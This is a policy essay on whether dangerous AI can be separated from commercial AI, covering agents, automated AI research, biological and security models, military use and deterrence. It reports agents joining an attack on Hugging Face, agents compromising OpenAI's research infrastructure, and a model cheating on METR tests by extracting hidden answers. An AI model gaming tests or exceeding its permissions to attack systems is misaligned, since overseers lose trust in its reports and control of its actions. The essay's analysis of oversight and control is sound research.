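| Training on long tasks | Teaches the model to plan, notice mistakes and keep going | Weights | Usually weeks, with a developer's computing power |

The first four parts are cheap and easy to copy. In June 2020, soon after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers, someone reportedly connected it to a command line and tried to make it work alone. GPT-3 made a poor agent because it lacked the part in the last row. AISI saw the same weakness in hacking models until late 2025.

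Autonomy therefore combines the ability to work for a long time without help, which is mostly in the weights, with permission to act, which the surrounding system sets. A rule could treat the two separately. Bengio and colleagues make a related distinction, describing agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and the actions open to it. Even a brilliant person cannot change the world if they are completely paralysed and cannot communicate.

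Giving a model the ability to work alone is harder than giving it permission to do so. OpenAI tried to turn gpt-oss into a hacker, for example, but the model still tended to give up too soon. A commercial model that lacked this ability would be some way from being a dangerous agent. Aguirre suggests developing such models by deliberately making them weak at planning or reluctant to answer questions about what to do.

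### What customers pay for

Customers, however, pay for AI that can work alone. In one software project, about 50 agent workflows took 11 days to port 535,496 lines of code, adapting an existing program to run in a different language or environment. A programmer who checked 400 lines an hour would need about 167 working days to read the result, so requiring a person to approve every line would have removed most of the benefit.

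Porting suits agents unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do, and automated tests can compare the two. The wider evidence is more mixed. McKinsey surveys show more large companies scaling up their use of agents, but fewer than half of companies report that AI has had any effect on their operating profit. Large firms clearly want agents, but the surveys do not show that most would lose much money today if they gave them up.

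The agents that companies want can also do serious damage. In July 2026, according to METR, about 700 agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

### Limits on ability and limits on permission

A limit on how long a model can work alone would not clearly separate dangerous AI from commercial frontier AI, because METR's scale of task lengths is continuous and the leading commercial models are at the top of it. The limit would also need constant revision and would restrict the ability that developers are working hardest to improve.

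Aguirre thinks society "may lose surprisingly little" by forgoing the most autonomous general systems. His case is reasonable for science, since AlphaFold is not an agent and biologists can use its predictions themselves. The port suggests that the loss would be larger for software and would grow as agents improve.

A ban on agents that leaves tools alone has another problem. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that language models which are mostly harmless as tools would speed up dangerous agents once somebody built them. A country could legally keep an excellent tool and later add the loop that makes it an agent, much as a state can keep a stock of uranium enriched to 20%. Centrifuges need weeks to enrich that uranium to weapons grade, but adding the loop takes minutes and leaves nothing for an inspector to find.

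Autonomy is also hard to measure. Tests of long tasks are reliable only if the model performs as well as it can, and outsiders cannot see what permissions a system has on another country's computers. The most measurable part of Aguirre's plan is a cap on how fast a system may compute while running, initially 10²⁰ operations per second. He roughly estimates that a model needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second to process text at human speed. At the upper figure, 50 copies working ten times faster than people would use 5 × 10¹⁸, or 5% of the cap. The cap might therefore restrain a very large swarm of agents, but it would not catch a project on the scale of the port.

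Limits on what a system may do are more promising, at least within one country. Rules can specify which actions require a person's approval, how much money a system may spend, which networks it may enter and what records its operator must keep, without defining which systems count as agents. The Singapore group recommends such measures, including giving each agent only the access its job requires and ensuring that people can interrupt it. For systems strong in all three properties, Aguirre would add strict liability, under which companies pay for harm even if nobody proves negligence. Developers could avoid this liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

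Human approval is only meaningful if it is selective. If an agent takes 1,000 steps a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing that one agent takes more than eight hours. Reviewers in that position stop checking, and Gwern sees signs of this among the human pilots who oversee American military drones. A rule that required approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as large payments, deletion of records or changes to other people's systems, would leave a person with a few decisions worth making. It would also have interfered very little with the porting project, since programmers can test new code before anyone relies on it.

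## Are AI systems that do AI research a separate category?

AI companies also use agents for AI research. The agents write training code, run experiments and find faults, and the resulting models make better agents for the next round. Strategists worry about this use more than most others, because a developer that speeds up its own research could turn a small lead into a large one. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls increasingly automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise", though experts disagree about how likely the extreme cases are.

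Suppose one developer is four months behind another and both improve at the same pace. The leader then reaches a level at which its agents make research five times as fast. The follower needs four months to reach that level, and in that time the leader makes 20 months of progress at the old pace. At the recent rate of improvement on Epoch's index, 20 months of progress is 25 points, about the gap between the best model of December 2024 and GPT-6 Astra. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues warn of this effect between states as well as firms in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

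The example assumes that the faster pace lasts and that the follower cannot copy the leader's results, for instance by distillation. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. The study's forecasters thought even a milder change unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, a forecaster with a strong track record, gave 8%. They answered before most of the developments of 2026.

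### What does the research

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a whole research system rather than a single agent. Three quantities determine the system's behavior. Recursive gain is how much a better AI raises the productivity of later research. Frontier hardness is how much harder each advance makes the next one. The delay is the time before an improvement speeds up research. The quality of the AI model mainly affects the gain, and the rest of the development process can absorb part of that effect.

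These systems appear to use the same models that companies sell or are about to sell. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. According to CSET, companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. In April, Anthropic was already asking its staff how much Mythos Preview sped up their work, two months before ordinary customers could buy a model of that class. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described a model trained only for AI research.

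OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) values its researchers' use of coding agents at the prices customers pay. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and one in ten used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those amounts come to about $150,000 and $1.75 million, which a rich customer could also spend.

A customer of an AI company could not buy its training code, access to its research infrastructure or enough chips to run its experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the remaining 90% to experiments whose weights were never used in a public product.

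The number of agents also sets these systems apart. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. OpenAI's research staff got 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for each day of human work.

### How much of the research agents do

Anthropic measures AI's role in its own research with an index that rates tasks on a scale that Epoch developed, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, the AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Mint's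 *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and that no area it measured had reached AL5.

Agents that lead a quarter of the work do not necessarily produce a quarter of the progress. If agents did 26% of the work instantly and the rest went no faster, research would finish only 1.35 times as quickly. The rest has also sped up, but the index does not measure by how much. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that, according to Anthropic, the field has no standard method for such measurements, and using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

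OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Allowing human direction makes the goal easier to meet. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully in the previous six months, as judged by an AI classifier, needed at least one human intervention. People still choose the priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

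Two assessments from 2026 found that the most advanced models fell short of transforming research. In June, METR (2026) concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. METR's own test of long tasks had not produced a robust figure, so it relied on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress, though that finding is consistent with a lasting 50% increase.

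METR has criticised the focus on full automation alone. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a risk report Anthropic published in February 2026, METR objects that the company's argument misses the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. It also cites its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind.

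Kirgis and colleagues tested the part of research that is hardest for agents. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for chips and full access to the web. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors, grading as conference reviewers would, rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

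The logs show where the agents went wrong. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. At the agents' request, other AI systems reviewed the work and pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both finished hours early with more than half of their model budget unspent.

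This study covers two papers, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Nobody has published such a test of GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5.

*AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* makes a different objection. A company can speed up its research by giving agents the parts they do well and leaving the rest to people, so testing whether agents can do research unaided reveals little about how fast the company is moving. That seems right about today's pace, but the test does help show how far the pace can rise, because the work agents cannot do takes up a growing share of researchers' time. The Decoder reports that human code review has already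 become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

### Whether progress feeds itself

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. This is a stricter condition than full automation, because automated researchers could also run into diminishing returns. To see whether current systems meet it, they multiply three quantities:

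- the return to research, meaning how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort;
- the rise in research effort when AI becomes more capable;
- the rise in capability when algorithms improve.

If the product is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one. They put the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. For the last quantity, they estimate that capability rises by 6.5 points on Epoch's index for each 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms. The product exceeds 1 only if each point on the index raises research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so to reach that threshold, the upgrade would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

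The best evidence on how much each point of AI progress raises productivity is a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave little or no help in February 2025 and count 16 points of progress since then, which implies a compounded gain of about 9% a point. They think the staff overestimated. In a METR survey, technical workers reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times.

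The result is sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold improvement a year. The table applies their formula to each combination, assuming research inputs still triple each year.

| Gain in productivity | Gain per index point | Product if algorithms improve threefold a year | Product if they improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
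| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |

The product exceeds 1 only under the most generous assumptions. Even those may overstate the loop's strength, because research inputs have recently grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. More spending on these agents could also raise the gain per point, which Cunningham and colleagues believe is increasing. The figures needed to settle this, such as how much companies spend on agents for research, are not public.

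Research can still speed up a good deal when the product is below 1. At 0.56, a lasting 1% increase in research effort eventually leads to another 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. METR was concerned about this kind of acceleration, which can happen without full automation.

The loop could also weaken. Testing better ideas may take more chips, and some algorithmic improvements only help in larger training runs. Agents may become very good at work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, but be much worse at choosing what to try. In its scenario for full self-improvement, Anthropic expects the pace to depend almost entirely on available compute, according to Tom's Hardware.

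### The skill is in the product

Helping with AI research mostly takes ordinary software skill, which is among the most popular things AI companies sell. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of all public code contributions on GitHub, the main site for sharing software. The engineering that the agents completed for Kirgis and colleagues is much like the work these customers pay for.

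A separate category defined by the model therefore fails the gap test. In January, OpenAI's researchers mostly asked agents to write code for research and infrastructure, and no feature of a model separates writing that code from writing code for a bank. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra to ordinary subscribers even though the model is rated High in AI self-improvement.

The skill is also hard to measure. In METR's test of long tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Two governments could therefore look at the same results and disagree in good faith about whether the model exceeds a limit.

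Anyone who already has a research organisation can easily use a commercial model for AI research, because the model needs no change. A company that gave up models able to do this work would also give up its coding business.

Good research judgment might be easier to separate from commercial AI, since current agents lack it and most programming customers can do without it. But drug companies, engineers and universities would pay for a system that chose its own hypotheses well. OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a company that had one would have strong reasons to sell a similar system.

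### The deployment is a separate activity

A developer can sell coding agents without using them to build its next model. The automated AI research that strategists fear requires an organisation to combine thousands of agents with frontier training code and the chips to run experiments, and only a few companies have all of these. Defined this way, automated AI research is an activity, not a kind of system, and a rule could cover it without restricting sales of coding agents.

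AI research is easier to distinguish from other uses of AI by the activity than by the model. A hospital's programmers may use the same agents as an AI company, but they have no frontier training code or large cluster of chips. Within an AI company, though, there is no natural stopping point. Claude's share of leading work could have stopped rising at 10% or 20% without any change in the kind of work it did. The clearest boundary is AL5, where people are no longer involved, but a company might speed up a great deal before reaching it.

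The companies' own figures give some idea of how long conversion takes. Before June 2026, the agents at OpenAI's research organisation did less work than its people, and by mid-August they did three times as much as its people. Anthropic went from under 1% to 26% in six months. Better models explain part of this growth, so a company that already had them could probably expand faster. A rival would have at most a few months' warning, and only if it could see the change.

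An inspector outside the company would probably see very little of the AI research done by agents, because chips running research agents look the same in satellite images as chips running customers' agents and draw similar power. The evidence is in company records, which Anthropic already collects in great detail. All the actions of its research agents pass through a monitor, which analysed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. An inspector with those logs could tell how much research the agents did, but would also be reading the company's most valuable secrets.

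*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes less intrusive measures, such as the capital share of research spending, which rises as spending shifts from salaries to computing. An auditor could check this share without reading any code, though a company might disguise it by recording research use of agents as customer service. METR has also published a method for analysing how much automation speeds up progress inside a developer.

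Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Such arrangements can restrict what evaluators publish. METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Inspectors from a rival government would need better terms, and the company would have more reason to refuse those terms.

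A developer can at least stop a research deployment. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to train its models. In August it placed tighter restrictions on Astra, and over the following week the chips assigned to Astra fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A rule that covered only the newest model would probably shift research to other models too.

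Using agents for AI research is easier to separate from a developer's commercial business than the model itself is. If only one developer stopped using them this way, it would keep its current products but fall behind on the next ones. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Anthropic has argued a pause by a single company would only change who leads, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for the industry to slow down together. If all the leading developers stopped using agents for research, each could keep its coding business and would mainly lose speed.

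A rule that stopped AI research agents would also slow safety research. OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will help make AI systems safer, and during one week in July Anthropic devoted about 12% of the compute for its AI-driven research to safety, compared with 6% of the compute for all its AI research. One week is a small sample, and compute is a poor measure of safety work that depends on people. But if those proportions are typical, the rule would cut a larger share of safety research than of other research.

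## Are biological, cyber and military models separate from commercial ones?

General-purpose models do office work, hacking and AI research with the same weights, but developers also build models for a single field. A model that handles only proteins, or one tuned to find software flaws, might be distinct enough to identify in a rule. Armed forces also have their own versions of AI models, which a treaty could in principle single out.

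### Models of proteins and genomes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. ESM3, from the American company EvolutionaryScale, is a family of models trained on the sequences, shapes and functions of proteins. A user supplies part of this information, such as a fragment of the chain and a keyword for the protein's function, and the model fills in the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) explains that a scientist can test thousands of variants this way much faster than a laboratory could.

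Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute released in 2025, does something similar with DNA. It learned to predict the next letter in the genomes of many kinds of organism, and it can propose new stretches of DNA or estimate whether a mutation is harmful. Neither model can write an email or a computer program. They differ from a chatbot in data, weights and customers, so they are far more distinct from one than Claude Mythos is from Claude Fable.

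They are also cheap to train. The largest version of ESM3 took about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which at six operations per weight per letter comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁴. At $2.50 per chip-hour, with chips averaging a third of their top speed, the two runs would cost roughly $2 million and $5 million, which a university or a start-up can raise.

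Both developers left some dangerous material out of the training data. The Arc Institute excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and EvolutionaryScale removed viral proteins and some toxins from the data for the downloadable version of ESM3. This is easier than filtering ordinary text, because biological databases label each sequence with the organism it came from. The exclusions matter little to most drug and enzyme designers but make the models much less useful to vaccine researchers. Because the weights are public, an outsider could fine-tune either model on the missing sequences. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered language models resisted such retraining for a while, but they did not test models of proteins or DNA.

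### Is ESM3 a general-purpose model?

European law seems to treat ESM3 as a different kind of system from a chatbot, so the law's most demanding safety rules do not apply to it. The duty to assess and reduce catastrophic risks covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model must show "significant generality" and be able to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", but the Act does not settle whether many tasks within biology are enough.

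Qureshi and colleagues find support both for and against counting ESM3 as a general-purpose model under the Act. One passage in the Act's preamble indicates that models with at least a billion weights, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose, and even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion weights. But the criteria in the European Commission's guidelines are that a model took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason. The guidelines list models of the weather or of physical systems as examples outside the rules. ESM3 neither reads nor writes human language, so it probably falls outside the rules too.

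Qureshi and colleagues think this defeats part of the Act's purpose, because the preamble names biological weapons among the systemic risks. An annex also lists biological sequences among the types of data the Commission can consider when it classifies a model. They recommend that the Commission designate ESM3 on its own initiative, which it can do for models below 10²⁵ operations, and then revise the guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

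They say that training the smallest ESM3, the version anyone can download, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations. That figure looks wrong, and it affects the legal argument. At six operations per weight per token, 1.4 billion weights and 771 billion tokens give only about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, so the small model would have had to go through its data about 165 times to reach their figure. The largest version, with 98 billion weights, would reach it in two or three passes. The downloadable model therefore probably misses the Commission's 10²³ threshold as well as the language requirement, so dropping that requirement would not be enough to bring it under the rules.

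The evidence that ESM3 is dangerous is weaker than the legal analysis. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that the model could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective, that no experiment supports them, and that their scheme combines obstacles such as getting materials and a laboratory into a single step. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

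A government can write a separate rule for biological models, as President Biden's 2023 executive order did. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) note in *Mind the Gap* that the order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. Training data are enough to identify a biological model but not to tell whether it is dangerous, because a model that designs proteins for medicine works in the same way as one that designs them for harm.

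### A drug-discovery model in reverse

Commercial models can be close to ones built for weapons. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company whose software proposed new drug molecules and used a model that predicted toxicity to mark down dangerous candidates. For a Swiss conference on how new technology might affect weapons, the researchers changed the software to reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours, on one of the company's own servers, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and the model predicted that some of the new ones would be even more toxic.

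These were predictions, and nobody made or tested the molecules. Somebody who wanted a weapon would still need ingredients, equipment and skill that the software does not supply. But the result suggests that even a narrow model is hard to split into a safe version and a dangerous one. The company could not have left out information about toxicity, because it needed that information to design safe drugs. The conversion took only an afternoon of computing and a change to the software's search criteria, so an inspector who examined the company's files the day before would have found an ordinary commercial product.

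### Models tuned for security work

Security models have the same problem, because finding a software flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. Google has been developing such models publicly for the longest time. It announced the experimental Sec-Gemini v1 in April 2025 (Burzstein and Tishchenko, 2025). In July 2026 it followed with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version of the general model 3.5 Flash fine-tuned to find, confirm and repair flaws. On 2 September, after two more general Flash models, it launched Gemini 3.8 Flash for everyone and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber for approved defenders, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026).

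The table gives results from Google's two announcements, Popa and Flynn's *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (2026) and *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*.

| Test | Security model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed flaws found in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript | 3.5 Flash Cyber: 55 | 3.5 Flash: 47; Claude Opus 4.6: 36 |
| Repairing flaws (CWE-Bench, run by an outside company) | 3.8 Flash Cyber: 47.2% | A leading frontier model: 47.8%, at much higher cost |
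| Correct repairs to flaws in Chrome | 3.8 Flash Cyber | 2.6 times as many as the best commercial models |

The V8 test is the cleanest comparison, because 3.5 Flash Cyber and 3.5 Flash differ mainly in the extra training. That training raised the count from 47 to 55, or 17%. Without it, 3.5 Flash was already 31% ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, another company's general model. Opus 4.6 was five months old by then, but Google could not use a newer Claude because later rival models refused the task. On a second test, of hard flaws in programs such as Chrome and Safari, 3.5 Flash Cyber also beat the newer general model 3.6 Flash by a wide margin. So by Google's own measurements, specialised training helps, at least for a small model.

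General progress seems to matter more than specialisation among the most capable models. GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many of Irregular's hacking tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol, and both are general models. Google used different tests, so the two gains are not directly comparable. Specialisation seems mainly to lower the price, since 3.8 Flash Cyber repairs flaws nearly as well as a much more expensive model.

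We cannot separate the two explanations for the 3.8 models, because Google compares the Cyber version with its predecessor and with larger models, but not with the ordinary 3.8 Flash. Google also says that both versions share a core, and that "rigorous training" in cybersecurity contributed to that core's gains in coding and reasoning, so the general model has had much of the security training too. The clearest remaining difference is that the Cyber version has looser safeguards and is available only to approved users. This is close to Anthropic's arrangement with Mythos and Fable, although Google does not say that the weights are identical.

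Google also says that it put repairing flaws ahead of exploiting them when it trained 3.5 Flash Cyber, but the model is not purely defensive. Popa and Flynn report that it took two hours to find serious flaws in Google's own services and then wrote an attack that worked every time. A ban on security-tuned models would take a cheap tool from defenders, while attackers could still use general models.

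### Government versions of commercial models

Claude Gov is a set of models that Anthropic offers to national security users. It is unusually well documented because Anthropic and its customer, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), went to court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the department has used Claude Gov since March 2025, through Anthropic's partner companies.

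The court described two main differences between Claude Gov and the commercial Claude. The commercial Claude has monitoring that detects activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Claude Gov's users also had fewer rules. As of January 2026 they could analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence, but their contract prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

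Neither difference requires new weights. The court also called Claude Gov "specially tailored", and Anthropic may have trained it to refuse less. In 2025 the commercial Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Even with different later training, Claude Gov would most likely share its original training run with the commercial Claude.

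Claude Gov differs from commercial Claude more in where it runs than in the model itself. Once Anthropic hands it over to the department or a contractor, the company cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or read the requests. The deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can update it only by supplying a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The armed forces therefore depend on the commercial developer for every improvement.

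Anthropic has no usage logs for Claude Gov, so a foreign inspector with complete access to Anthropic would still not know whether the Pentagon was using Claude to sort paperwork or choose targets.

### The dispute over two uses

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the department would either label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

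Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label, which he made formal in early March. But the government kept discussing Anthropic's most dangerous model with the company, and the order cites April news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos.

Two courts then reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the California court found the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and it struck down the label under a law about sabotage by an "adversary". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second label under a law that covers the risk from "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The vote was two to one. The dissenting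 judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

The case is not over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

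Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The appeals court's majority still held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, based partly on a government agency's complaint that Claude had refused its researchers' questions. If the court is right, a commercial developer's decisions about what its model should refuse can persist in the weights and affect military operations, even when the developer has no access to the copy in use.

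Anthropic and the department disagreed about what the department could do with Claude, but neither claimed that the disputed uses needed a different model. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, so one company's contract terms could not have kept general-purpose AI out of those uses.

### What general ability hides

Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, explains why this arrangement makes military intentions hard to read. He applies Vaynman and Volpe's idea of distinguishability to each stage of a model's development. The chips that run climate models can also run military simulations. A model that helps doctors with diagnosis can help medics on a battlefield, and one tuned for a firm's deliveries can organise an army's supplies. Every state has economic reasons to adopt such models widely, so a rival can infer little about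 a state's intentions from their spread. Hickey listed OpenAI as his employer, and the company has since announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon.

His argument implies that narrow models should be easier to recognise, because he expects switching to military uses to take less effort as models become more general. That fits ESM3, which is clearly not a logistics planner. But the drug-discovery case is a reason not to rely on this, because a narrow model that is hard to move to another field can still be very easy to switch from good to bad purposes within its own.

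By Hickey's account, an army converting a commercial model has to connect the model to its equipment, test it for military tasks and make it work with existing systems, besides doing any extra training. Anthropic's clearance to support classified projects took 18 months of vetting, and Trump allowed the department six months to remove Claude from its systems. These steps take far longer than changing a filter, but a state can complete most of them in peacetime and then put a newer commercial model into a system that already exists.

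Some military AI is built separately from commercial models. Khlaaf and colleagues discuss Gospel and Lavender, targeting systems that the Israeli military used in Gaza, which are not general-purpose models. They argue that narrow systems built for one military task can do it better than general ones. But they also report that AI companies are working with armed forces to fine-tune commercial models on military data. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, commercial development comes first because private companies lead AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons.

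Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that armed forces may need to insulate their AI from commercial models, because anyone can study a commercial model for weaknesses and its training data may contain personal information that helps an enemy find targets. The Pentagon's complaint about Claude's refusals is another reason for separation. Armed forces could therefore choose to make their models more distinct, much as missiles became easier to tell from space rockets once the superpowers put them in silos. The main obstacle is cost. A government that trained its own general model would have to match the spending of the leading companies. If it fine-tuned a commercial model instead, the result would still have the ability that the company sells to everyone else.

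## What does a blurred line do to deterrence and agreements?

The overlap between military and commercial AI makes it harder for states to restrain one another, because it is harder to define what would trigger a threatened response or what a treaty forbids.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the best-known threat of this kind in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into lasting dominance. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, a state threatens to strike before its rival has finished building its AI, rather than to retaliate after an attack as a nuclear power does. Its options run from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. The attacker begins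 with the mildest, which gives the rival a chance to back down.

### What would trigger an attack

The main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines as "fully autonomous AI research and development". Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs doing all the research. Anthropic already runs agents on that scale under human supervision. Its ordinary work therefore differs from Hendrycks's example only in the amount of human involvement, which a foreign government can hardly see from outside.

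The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, predicts in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a blurred line will make deterrence fail. It expects "salami slicing", in which a state approaches the line in steps so small that no single one justifies an attack. It also thinks the gap between acceptable uses, such as autonomous programming, and a decisive advantage is too small for a rival to respond in time. An earlier trigger based on what models can do would also apply to better programming tools, and developers cannot reliably predict their next model's abilities.

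Hendrycks and his co-authors saw part of this problem. They want states to learn to "distinguish between destabilizing AI projects and acceptable use", so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves consumers. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether the United States or China could do so accurately and in time. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was racing ahead. They might also miss a real advance, since new algorithms leave fewer traces than data centres. American officials said that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised them in January 2025.

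False alarms could easily outnumber real ones, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a state watches 20 large computing projects, one of which is a bid for dominance. Its analysts recognise a real bid 90% of the time and mistake an innocent project for one 10% of the time. On average they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two alarms in three will be false. For only one alarm in ten to be false, they would have to misjudge only about one innocent project in 190 while still recognising 90% of real bids.

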